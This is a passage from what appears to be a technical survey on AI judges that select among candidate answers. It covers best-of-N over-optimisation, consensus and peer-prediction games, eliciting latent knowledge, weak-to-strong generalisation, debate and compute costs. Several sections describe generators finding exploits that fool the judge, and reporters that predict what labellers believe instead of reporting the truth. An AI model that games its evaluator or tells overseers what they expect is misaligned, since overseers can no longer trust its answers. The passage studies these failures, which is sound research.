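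Averaging f over questions can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose f averages 0.05 because the judge accepts every wrong answer to one question in 20 and no wrong answers to the others. With p = 0.05 and t = 0.9, sampling until the judge accepts an answer then gives the right one on 95% of questions, compared with 49% if f were 0.05 on every question. The public tests of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, are close to this pattern, with no false positives on most problems and high rates on a few.

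Near-copies among the candidates are another problem, and Iyengar's formula doesn't cover them. If 40 of 100 candidates repeat the same wrong solution, the judge will probably accept nearly all of them or nearly none, so the pool contains far fewer than 100 independent attempts.

Adding a second generator or more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, and mixing them raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected from independent failures. A third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Replacing one call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, and selection accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA,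 the extra calls reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised selection accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. For a given question and a large pool, extra calls make accepted answers more accurate only if they lower the ratio f/t.

### Returning the highest score

A judge that ranks candidates has no fixed threshold for acceptance, so the score a correct answer has to beat rises with the number of candidates, N. If the scores of wrong candidates follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, the highest of 100 is 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2. The best score among correct candidates also rises. Iyengar proves that, as N grows, selection accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among candidates at the top of the score range, which may be quite different from their share among candidates with good but lower scores.

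In an invented example, 10% of candidates are correct, and half of these get a high score. Another 0.5% of candidates are wrong but also get a high score. One candidate in 1,000 is wrong and gets the top score because it exploits a weakness in the judge. The rest get a low score, and the system breaks ties at random.

| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains an exploit | Coverage | Selection accuracy |
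|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% | 42% |
| 100 | 10% | nearly 100% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 33% |

As the number of candidates grows, selection accuracy first rises because the pool is more likely to contain a correct answer. It falls once most pools also contain an exploit, a wrong answer that the judge scores highly. Exploits are rare enough that a test on a few hundred single answers would probably include none.

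### Over-optimisation curves

Cobbe and colleagues saw this rise and fall in their 2021 experiments on school arithmetic. With a judge of 6 billion parameters, accuracy improved as the number of candidates per problem increased to 400, then declined. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the judge.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced the curve much further. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller judges on its preferences. The large model's "gold" score measures approval and not correctness, so there is no coverage to compare it with. As they selected the best of more and more answers, the judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Its gain followed

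d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the generator's usual ones. Here n is the number of candidates, and α and β depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with pools of up to 60,000.

The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at about 1,400 candidates, and using 60,000 would reduce the gain by only 7%. The decline is slow because KL grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, from about 3.6 for 100 candidates to 10 for 60,000.

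Training the generator against the judge has no such restraint. Each update starts from the generator produced by the previous one, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual result, in which the training reward keeps climbing while results on other tests peak and then decline. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, however, training needed more KL than selection to over-optimise, and its gold score peaked higher.

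The judge's training data also limits how much selection can achieve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, KL), where M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from. The formula fitted well in their tests, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and 600 answers per prompt, again with a large reward model as the standard. If KL is large enough not to limit the gain, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. Once KL exceeds log M, stronger selection adds no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

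### The gap that recent judges leave

Recent comparisons of trained judges on questions with known answers mostly use small pools of candidates. Liu's experiment uses 12 candidates per question. Its judges include AceMath-72B, which scores a solution directly, and ThinkPRM-14B, which generates reasoning about the solution before scoring it. The figures are percentages of questions, and the gap is in percentage points.

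| Judge | Domain | Selection accuracy | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B | MATH-500 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | MATH-500 | 93.6 | 98.6 | 5.0 |
| AceMath-72B | GPQA Diamond | 30.3 | 53.0 | 22.7 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | GPQA Diamond | 26.8 | 53.0 | 26.2 |

Reasoning before scoring didn't help here, but ThinkPRM is also a much smaller model. Its GPQA result is puzzling because Liu describes a rule that replaces a judge's choice with the majority vote when the judge's scores separate right and wrong answers poorly. ThinkPRM's scores failed that check on GPQA, so its result should have matched the vote's 33.3%.

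*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because all its judges began as the same 4-billion-parameter model. One part of the proposed judge writes an evaluation of the candidates, and a second part uses it to score them. Training rewards evaluations that lead to scores matching the known ranking. On mathematics problems, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.685 with the true order, compared with 0.606 for a judge that scores directly. Ignoring ties, this means it put about 84% of pairs in the right order, up from 80%. On safety questions, its correlation was lower than the direct judge's, at 0.850 compared with 0.929. The mathematics problems had only two to eight answers each, so the experiment can't show how such a judge would handle the best-looking answer among several hundred.

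Combining weak judges also works better in some domains than in others. Weaver merges the scores of many reward models and language model judges. In Iyengar's reanalysis of its released scores, Weaver selected a correct answer on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems when choosing among 4 to 64 candidates. On GPQA, it selected a correct answer only about 43% of the time, while accepting or rejecting candidates with a single judge call reached 46–49%.

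By comparison, when the pool is very large, majority voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%, a gap of 55 points.

### Choosing the number of candidates

A developer can measure the whole curve from one stored pool per question. The pool should contain M labelled candidates, with M at least as large as any N under consideration. After sorting them from the lowest score to the highest, the candidate in position i has the top score in a random subset of N with probability

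(i − 1 choose N − 1) / (M choose N).

The selection accuracy for a question is the sum of these probabilities over its correct candidates, and averaging it over questions gives the curve. For a random pair of the candidates for Beth's cookies, selection accuracy equals the coverage, 0.4, because the judge ranks the only correct candidate first.

The developer should choose N using some of the questions and measure accuracy at that N on the others, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck. If several values of N do about equally well, the smallest is the safest and uses the least compute. Extending the curve beyond the measured range is risky because an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 candidates may not appear in a smaller pool.

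Iyengar tested a method for using a labelled sample, typically with 32 candidates per question, to choose the generators, the number of candidates, and how much or how strictly to verify. At least one version of the method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting, while each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The method was less successful at predicting accuracy when the system returns the highest-scoring candidate. On software repairs, its average error was 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple fitted curve.

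How strict the judge should be also depends on N. On 492 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, requiring a judge's score of at least 0.5 lowered the share solved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no other candidate to use. A strict threshold was worthwhile with four or more attempts, but returning the highest-scoring repair beat every fixed threshold from two attempts to 16, the most tested.

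### When to abstain

If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and no answer is worth 0, answering pays when the probability q of being right satisfies q − c(1 − q) > 0, or

q > c / (1 + c).

For c = 4 the cutoff is 80%. On the hard question at the start of this section, the system should answer if the judge's false-positive rate is 0.01, which gives 83%, and abstain if it is 0.05, which gives 49%.

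The developer should estimate q from selected answers at the same N the system will use. A score of 0.9 may mean a 90% chance of being right for a random candidate, but the highest of 100 scores is more likely to be an overestimate. The developer can correct for this by grouping held-out selected answers by score and counting how many are right in each group.

A system can also use agreement between models to decide when to answer. Liu's panel of four models was almost always right on MATH-500 when all four agreed. Requiring only three of the four to agree raised the share of problems the panel could answer from 85% to 94%, with 98.5% accuracy. On GPQA, even unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time, so a user with c = 4 should not rely on them without other evidence.

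### Adding votes to the score

Voting can protect against the rare wrong solutions that a judge scores highly. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a vote on the final answer among the highest-scoring solutions than by returning the single highest-scoring one. The best results came from a vote among the top 3 to 5 when there were 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 when there were 3,200.

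The example with exploits shows why this works. A set of 1,000 candidates contains on average one exploit and about 55 other high-scoring candidates, 50 of them correct. The top 30 will usually contain one or two exploits and more than 25 correct solutions. If the correct solutions share one final answer, that answer almost always wins the vote, whereas the highest-scoring candidate is correct only 33% of the time.

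Voting doesn't help when the generator keeps repeating a wrong answer that the judge also rates highly, and it does harm when a popular mistake outvotes a correct answer that the judge ranked first, as in the score-weighted vote on Beth's cookies. A developer can rank answers by the judge's score plus λ times the logarithm of each answer's vote share, choosing both λ and N on held-out questions.

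## Questions for which no correct answers are known

Developers need known answers to choose the number of candidates, set a threshold and test a judge. But a judge would be most useful where nobody knows the answers, for example when deciding which of several proposed molecules might treat a new disease. Developers can try to manage without known answers by making judges agree with one another. Or they can train a judge on questions that people can check and hope that it also works on questions they can't.

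### Reconciling a model's answers with its verdicts

A language model can write an answer or judge one, and the two uses often give conflicting results. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Consensus Game*, reconcile them without labels or further training. The same model plays the generator and the judge in a game with three steps:

1. A coin toss selects "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the result.
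2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list of candidates to convey the result.
3. The judge sees only the answer and guesses whether the toss selected "correct" or "incorrect".

Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the true answer. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the generator could use "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect", and both players would score 1 if the judge interpreted the answers this way. Neither could score higher by changing its strategy alone, so this arrangement is an equilibrium even though it labels a false answer as correct.

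To avoid such equilibria, Jacob and colleagues penalise each player for moving away from its starting probabilities, which come from the language model. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence from those probabilities. After many rounds, the generator's probability for candidate y when asked for a correct answer is proportional to

π₁(y) × exp(Q(y)/λ),

where π₁ is the starting probability and Q is half the judge's average probability that y is correct. The experiments used λ = 0.1, so a candidate that the judge always accepts gains a factor of up to e⁵, or 148, over one that it always rejects.

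The game therefore amplifies any preference the two players share. Suppose the only candidates are a misconception and the truth, and both players start by giving the misconception 60% probability. With these settings, they end up giving it more than 99%. If the judge instead starts by giving the truth 70%, the truth wins because the judge's preference is stronger than the generator's.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters. The "contrast" column is for a method that compares how probable each answer is when the prompt asks for a correct answer and when it asks for an incorrect one. The generator's probabilities at the start of the game come from this comparison.

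| Benchmark | Generator | Generator with contrast | Judge | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, the final accuracy exceeded the 56.0% published for a LLaMA model five times as large. But most of the gain came from the contrast, and the game added only about two points. On HHH, the game's result was eight points below that of the judge alone.

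The game also added little where a shared error was likely. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, the judge scored 39.1% alone and 38.6% after the game. On school arithmetic, the game scored 23.0% and a majority vote over the same 20 candidates scored 22.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Paying judges for informative verdicts

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that a judge rewarded for agreeing with the generator may get a higher reward for accepting a false answer than for rejecting it. They use several judges and reward each one according to how its verdicts relate to those of the others. This is a form of *peer prediction*, a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them.

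The judges mark a batch of answers as correct or incorrect, and the system splits the batch into two parts. For each part and each pair of judges, it counts four outcomes:

- a answers that both judges call correct;
- b answers that only the first calls correct;
- c answers that only the second calls correct;
- d answers that both call incorrect.

It then computes the determinant, ad − bc, for each part and multiplies the two results. A judge's payment is the sum of these products over all the other judges. If the first judge calls every answer correct, c and d are zero, so the determinant is zero and the judge earns nothing. Random guessing also earns nothing on average. If judges were instead paid simply for agreeing, they could earn the maximum by approving everything.

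The guarantee concerns each judge's *signal*, its own impression of whether an answer is correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with at least two judges and four answers in a batch, reporting the signal gives a judge its highest expected payment whatever the others do. "Truthful" here means faithful to the signal, which may itself be wrong. The proof also makes several assumptions:

- all the answers in a batch come from the same distribution, and each judge uses one rule to turn its signals into reports;
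- the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed;
- each pair's signals are informative about each other, which means that the determinant of their joint probabilities is not zero.

Even then, reversing every verdict leaves a judge's payment unchanged, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. The verdicts therefore indicate the truth only if the judges are right more often than wrong and don't share their errors.

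Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that the judges' errors are independent because the models process their inputs separately. This stops the judges from communicating, but they can still have learned the same mistakes. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.47 between model families, which suggests that they often have. The three judges in the experiments were also closely related. One was the same Qwen model that generated the answers, and another was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained.

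### Three judges with one misconception

Suppose three judges assess 100 answers, half of them true. Twenty of the answers, ten true and ten false, depend on whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. All three judges believe it does and get these 20 wrong, but they get the other 80 right.

The judges give identical verdicts, so each pair agrees on "correct" for half the answers and on "incorrect" for the other half. The matrix of these shares has determinant 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ignoring a constant factor, the expected payment from each peer is the square of this determinant, 0.0625, so each judge earns 0.125 from two peers.

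Suppose judge A learns the truth about knuckles and reports it. A then agrees with B on only 80 answers, and the determinant falls to 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. A earns the square of this, 0.0225, from each of B and C. The total is 0.045, about a third of what A earned before. The table gives A's payment for each combination of reports.

| B and C on the 20 answers | A repeats the misconception | A reports the truth |
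|---|---|---|
| Both repeat the misconception | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| One repeats it, one reports the truth | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Both report the truth | 0.045 | 0.125 |

Judge A earns most by matching its peers, whether or not they are right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only strategies that use the same rule for every answer to turn a judge's signal into a report. A judge that knows both the truth and its peers' beliefs has more options, and can earn more by predicting what the peers will say. If all three judges hold the misconception, they all vote wrongly on the 20 answers, and nobody can detect the error from the payments.

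The method raised accuracy in the experiments. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the judges' vote after the game and of the best single judge before it.

| Benchmark | Best single judge before | Vote after the game |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The weaker judges changed most. On ARC-Challenge, one judge's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 86.2%, while that of the Qwen judge, the strongest at the start, rose only from 82.9% to 85.0%. The weaker judges may mainly have learned to follow the strongest. On GPQA, all three started below the 25% expected from guessing, and the vote stayed below 25%. The convergence result assumes that the judges start close to truthful reporting, so it doesn't show that the game can lead judges who share an error to report truthfully.

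### A model that marks its own answers

In *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, ryan_greenblatt (2021) proposed a simpler scheme that uses only one model. The model answers questions, a copy of it judges whether the answers are truthful, and the model is trained to give answers that the copy approves. The scheme needs questions but no labels. He expected little improvement in truthfulness, and thought the model would probably learn to write in a style that looked truthful to itself.

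If the generator and the judge, which are copies of the same model, both treat a misconception as true, training rewards it. If the judge rejects the misconception, training can help the generator use information the model already contains. The post also suggests giving the judge relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia, then training it to reach the same verdicts without them. This version is more promising because the passages can correct an error that both copies share, though it depends on the quality of the source.

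Later experiments support the view that such training mostly uses what a model already has. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards and substitute rewards that require no answer key. Success depended on the model's earlier training and on whether its written reasoning supported its answers. When training failed, the reward quickly stopped rising and the models memorised answers that their reasoning did not justify. Their outputs remained varied, so variety was not a reliable sign that training was working. Training the models on worked reasoning beforehand restored their ability to generalise, and the paper recommends this over longer reinforcement learning.

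### Two judges that fit the same labels

Training on questions with known answers avoids rewarding a shared error if the labels are accurate. The difficulty is in applying the judge to questions that the labellers couldn't answer. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A *reporter* attached to the model that predicts the camera footage answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

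Because people can't reliably label scenes in which a strong AI has acted in ways they don't understand, the natural plan is to train the reporter on scenes they can label, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The direct translator and the human simulator would give the same answers in training. The prediction model might represent what is at each point in space, and the direct translator would convert this into a human category such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator would use only the video and the AI's actions.

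The same ambiguity applies to a judge that chooses among answers, which may report what is true or predict what a labeller would say. If the labellers are right about all 1,000 questions in a test set, a perfect truth-reporter and a perfect labeller-predictor both score 100%. If the labellers make 20 predictable mistakes, the truth-reporter scores 98% against their labels and the labeller-predictor still scores 100%, so the wrong judge gets the higher test score. On harder questions, where the labellers would be right only 60% of the time, the labeller-predictor's true accuracy falls to 60%, but there are no reliable labels to show this.

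*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this problem. According to the first, if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances predicts the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs.

The second assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any of the models that perform perfectly in training, it may produce either an honest model or one that predicts the evaluator's judgments. For example, an engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss subtle faults in programs written to deceive. The labels for the simple programs can't show whether a judge trained on them has learned to find faults or to predict the engineer's verdict.

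The second theorem shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Actual training methods favour some solutions over others, and a method that favoured truth-reporters would fall outside the theorem. Both theorems also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption the problem is probably harder, because a model's knowledge may not correspond neatly to human concepts.

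Friedl and colleagues distinguish an honest answer, which is the one the model considers most probable, from a truthful answer, which is one that is true. The two coincide only when the model is capable enough and has enough information, so an honest judge can still be wrong about a question it lacks the evidence to settle.

### Ways to favour the truth-reporter

A human simulator ignores the prediction model's hidden knowledge, so its answers should be easy to predict from the video, while a direct translator's should vary with facts that the camera doesn't show. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a training reward based on this difference, which favors answers that are hard to predict or that change when the prediction model's internal state changes. It also gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose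 one of the situations that a person would consider possible, then answers as if it were real. The reporter's answers would vary as much as the reward requires without being any more truthful.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of different quality and telling it how good each one is. Developers then ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. If the model has learned how verdicts change as evaluators improve, it may draw on knowledge that none of the actual evaluators had. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model might extrapolate to the truth or only to the views of a slightly more careful person.

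The test with deliberately reversed labels can check some of this, but it is less informative about the mistakes human labellers make, because the judge may have learned those mistakes from its original training text.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogous case at OpenAI in which the correct answers are known but hidden from the student. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. The main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

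(student's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (large model's best accuracy − small model's accuracy).

If the small model scores 60%, the large model can reach 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied the small model would score 60% and recover none of it.

When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks with labels from a small model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. An additional training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But the results were poor for reward modeling, the task closest to training a judge. No method worked consistently across language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling.

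Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the experiments may be too optimistic. First, a large language model has probably learned a great deal about how people think and err, so it could easily learn to predict human labellers. It may have no such understanding of a small model's errors, which would make them harder to copy. Second, the large model's training text includes many human answers to tasks like those in the experiments, and knowledge beyond what people have written may be harder to draw out.

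Theory also suggests that the type of mistake matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier result that a student can outperform its supervisor when the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. This complements the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which applies when the model can learn the mistakes. Labellers' random mistakes may therefore do little harm, but a capable judge is likely to learn a common misconception that affects many labels in the same way.

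Several recent papers identify conditions for success:

- *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the supervisor must itself be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that training for too long makes the student copy its errors.
- *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports tests on hundreds of language model checkpoints, in which the ability emerged abruptly as pre-training progressed. Its theory holds that pre-training gives the student a starting point from which it can overcome the supervisor's systematic bias.
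- *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses reward models on the assumption that pre-training has already given the student the features relevant to each task. On this account, the weak labels help the student use those features.

These results are encouraging if the judge already has the knowledge it needs, but they don't show that weak labels can supply missing knowledge. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines student models that learn preferences from weaker models and warns that improvements on familiar data may not carry over when the preferences change. A judge trained on checkable answers faces the same risk when it is used on answers that can't be checked.

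*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors to handle distribution shifts. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. It typically gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one was best. Starting with unanimous labels excludes many isolated mistakes, but if all the supervisors share a misconception, the student would learn it in the first stage.

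### From easy questions to hard ones

Labellers may be reliable only on easy questions, so another option is to train on those alone. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compared models trained on easy and hard examples, testing both on hard ones. Compared with using no training labels, easy examples gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. Training on easy examples can even give better results when labels for hard questions are expensive or often wrong.

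The share recovered may begin to fall when the test questions are much harder than the training questions. Measures of difficulty also differed on which examples were hardest, so a developer can't easily tell how much harder new questions are than the ones a judge was trained on. All the test questions had reliable human labels, and the models may have seen some of the answers before. The experiments therefore cover questions that people find hard but can still answer.

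These results concern models that answer questions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applies the idea to judges by training reward models on easy mathematics problems and using them to score solutions to harder ones. A reward model can score a solution without the correct final answer, which an answer check would need. Mathematics suits this method because long solutions often consist of steps that also occur in solutions to easy problems. A judge of medical forecasts can't rely on this overlap to the same extent.

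Debate might also make hard answers easier to judge. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research at New York University and Anthropic, describes debates in which two debaters argue for opposite answers. The judge is supposed to decide only if the evidence is fully convincing. In one experiment, human judges answered questions about long stories but could read only the excerpts that human debaters quoted. They reached about 84% accuracy, roughly ten points more than with a single adviser, but confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

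In early experiments with Claude 2 as debater and judge, the judge's accuracy rose during training even as the debaters became more persuasive. The eventual plan is to train judges in fields where answers can be checked and then use them in much harder ones. The speaker says it is "a big open question" whether this works, and that people may have blind spots that no amount of training removes.

### Answers that arrive later

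Some questions have no known answer now but will have one later. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Developers can test a judge's choices in the same way if they record those choices and all the candidates before the answer is known.

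Researchers should also record what the labellers believe before the answers are known. Suppose the answers to 300 questions eventually become known, and the labellers were wrong about 40 of them. A judge that predicts what the labellers believe would do badly on those 40, while a judge that reports the truth and has enough information should do about as well on them as on other questions of similar difficulty. A good result on the 40 would show that the judge doesn't just predict these labellers, although it might still predict what better-informed labellers would believe.

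Forecasts provide the most direct test. They are usually measured by the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25. A judge therefore gets its best average score by stating its actual estimate, regardless of other judges' estimates.

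Forecasts can test whether a judge's probabilities match events that neither it nor its labellers could have looked up, provided that its training data and any documents it can search predate those events. The test needs many events because one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. Questions about the same event also add less information than independent ones. If each event settles ten questions and results for the same event have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,050 questions provide as much information as 190 independent ones. The available questions tend to be about matters that resolve soon and clearly, and forecasts about the effects of a policy that nobody adopts never resolve.

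**Formalised proofs** are a way to test judges of mathematics. Someone translates an informal proof into a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. If every step passes, the theorem is proved as stated in the formal version. But the original proof that the judge accepted may still have been incomplete, because the translator may have changed the statement slightly or repaired a gap. Failure to finish a translation isn't evidence that the proof is wrong, because the work may just be difficult.

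Mathematicians tend to formalise important proofs that they already believe, so few wrong proofs enter the test. Suppose people try to formalise 200 proofs, complete 190 and find a serious error in the other ten. A judge that accepts everything would be right 95% of the time. Even if a better judge rejected all ten wrong proofs, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The published results for DeepSeekMath-V2 also omit this rate. Developers who want to measure it should collect failed proofs as carefully as successful ones.

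**Replications** can test judges of scientific findings. A successful replication is evidence that an effect occurs again under similar conditions, but it doesn't establish why the effect occurs. Replication results are also noisy labels. Suppose half of a set of findings are real, a replication detects a real effect 80% of the time, and 2.5% of false findings appear to replicate by chance. A judge that classified every finding correctly would agree with only 89% of the replication results, and 17% of the findings that failed to replicate would be real.

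Researchers often choose studies to replicate because they are famous, surprising or cheap to repeat. A judge that does well on short psychology experiments may do badly on medical treatments whose effects take decades to appear. It may also predict replication from the original study's sample size without assessing the claim, so the test should include a baseline that uses only the sample size. If researchers know how likely each kind of study was to be chosen for replication, they can give more weight to the kinds that are rarely chosen, but weighting cannot correct for the absence of studies that nobody could repeat.

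## How much compute and data the approach needs

A developer's budget for a judge covers generating candidate answers for training, labelling them, training the judge, and running it on new questions. The judge has to run again for every new question, so running it can take up most of a busy service's budget. A research project that answers only a few thousand questions may spend nearly its whole budget on training.

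### Judging at use

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) estimates computation with a common rule. A model with P parameters performs about 2 × P × T arithmetic operations to read or write T tokens.

Suppose a generator with 70 billion parameters writes 64 candidates of 2,000 tokens each. That takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations (2 × 70 billion parameters × 128,000 tokens). The table compares three judges for these candidates.

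| Judge | Operations | Relative to generation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, reads each candidate once | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.1 |
| 70 billion parameters, reads each candidate once | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 70 billion parameters, writes 2,000 tokens eight times per candidate | 1.4 × 10¹⁷, before reading | 8, before reading |

When reading the candidates is included, the last judge uses 9 times as much compute as generation if the system saves the results of its first reading of each candidate, and 16 times as much if it rereads the candidate for every check.

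The rule leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller formula, in which attention adds about 2dT² operations per layer when the model reads T tokens, where d is the model's width. For a model with L layers and P parameters, attention increases the compute by a fraction dLT/P. With 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the increase is 2% at 2,000 tokens, 15% at 16,000 and 100% at about 107,000.

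Operation counts also predict running time poorly. A model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, and it has to fetch its parameters from memory for each new token, so a judge that writes is slower than its operation count suggests. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, P should count only those parameters.

Sometimes the question takes more compute to process than the candidate answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studies questions about videos, and its judge processes the video again along with all the candidates in one pass. The paper reports the number of passes but no ratio of tokens or time, on the grounds that such a ratio would mostly reflect how the researchers had set up their system.

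Montgomery and colleagues applied their formula to real solutions to AIME 2025 problems. Writing 32 candidates for one problem with a 32-billion-parameter generator took an average of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge that reads the candidates without writing out any reasoning added 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2%. This is less than the 4.7% ratio of the models' sizes because the judge reads only the final write-up, not the reasoning that precedes it. Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning, took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations to check all 32 candidates once, about 1.5 times as many as writing them took.

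### Training in rounds

Training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter, three times as many as processing it without training. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter generator produces 64 candidate solutions for each of 20,000 training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter judge trains on them once. In each adversarial round, the generator then produces the same number of new solutions and trains on them with the judge's score as the reward.

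| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Write the initial candidates (once) | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Train the judge (each round) | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Score the generator's new solutions (each round) | 0.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Write the new solutions and train the generator (each round) | 14.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Total for four rounds | 67 × 10²⁰ |

About 90% of the compute in each round goes to the generator, the judge's opponent. Four rounds use as much compute as answering and judging about 340,000 questions with this system, while training a judge once on the initial candidates uses the equivalent of 24,000 questions. But a developer who already planned to train the generator by reinforcement learning needs extra compute only for the judge.

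Liu and colleagues measured the extra training time for the Generative Adversarial Reasoner, with a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator. Ordinary reinforcement learning took 16 hours, and joint training took 19 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors. The discriminator writes a brief analysis, then its verdict, then its reasons. The system stops it after 128 tokens, which usually cuts off only some of the reasons. Without this limit, training took 43 hours and the generator was no more accurate. Training on only the first three slices of each solution took six hours.

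The table sets these figures beside those for three other systems.

| System | Problems or demonstrations | Source of labels | Training | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner (Liu and colleagues) | Dataset of 220,000 problems | Known answers, reference solutions, and o4-mini's verdicts on slices from a tenth of the data | 500 steps for the judge alone, then 400 joint steps | 8 H100s, 19 hours |
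| VARL (Damani and colleagues) | 22,000 bug fixes, 25,000 stories, 15,000 Countdown tasks | Demonstrations, with unit tests or a model's preferences as the other reward | One pass through the data, eight outputs per prompt | Not stated |
| Prover-verifier game (Kirchner and colleagues) | School arithmetic plus about 100,000 synthetic problems | Known answers | Five rounds in the robustness tests, with 4,000 or 8,000 generator steps per round in fixed-length runs | Undisclosed; model sizes given only as ratios |
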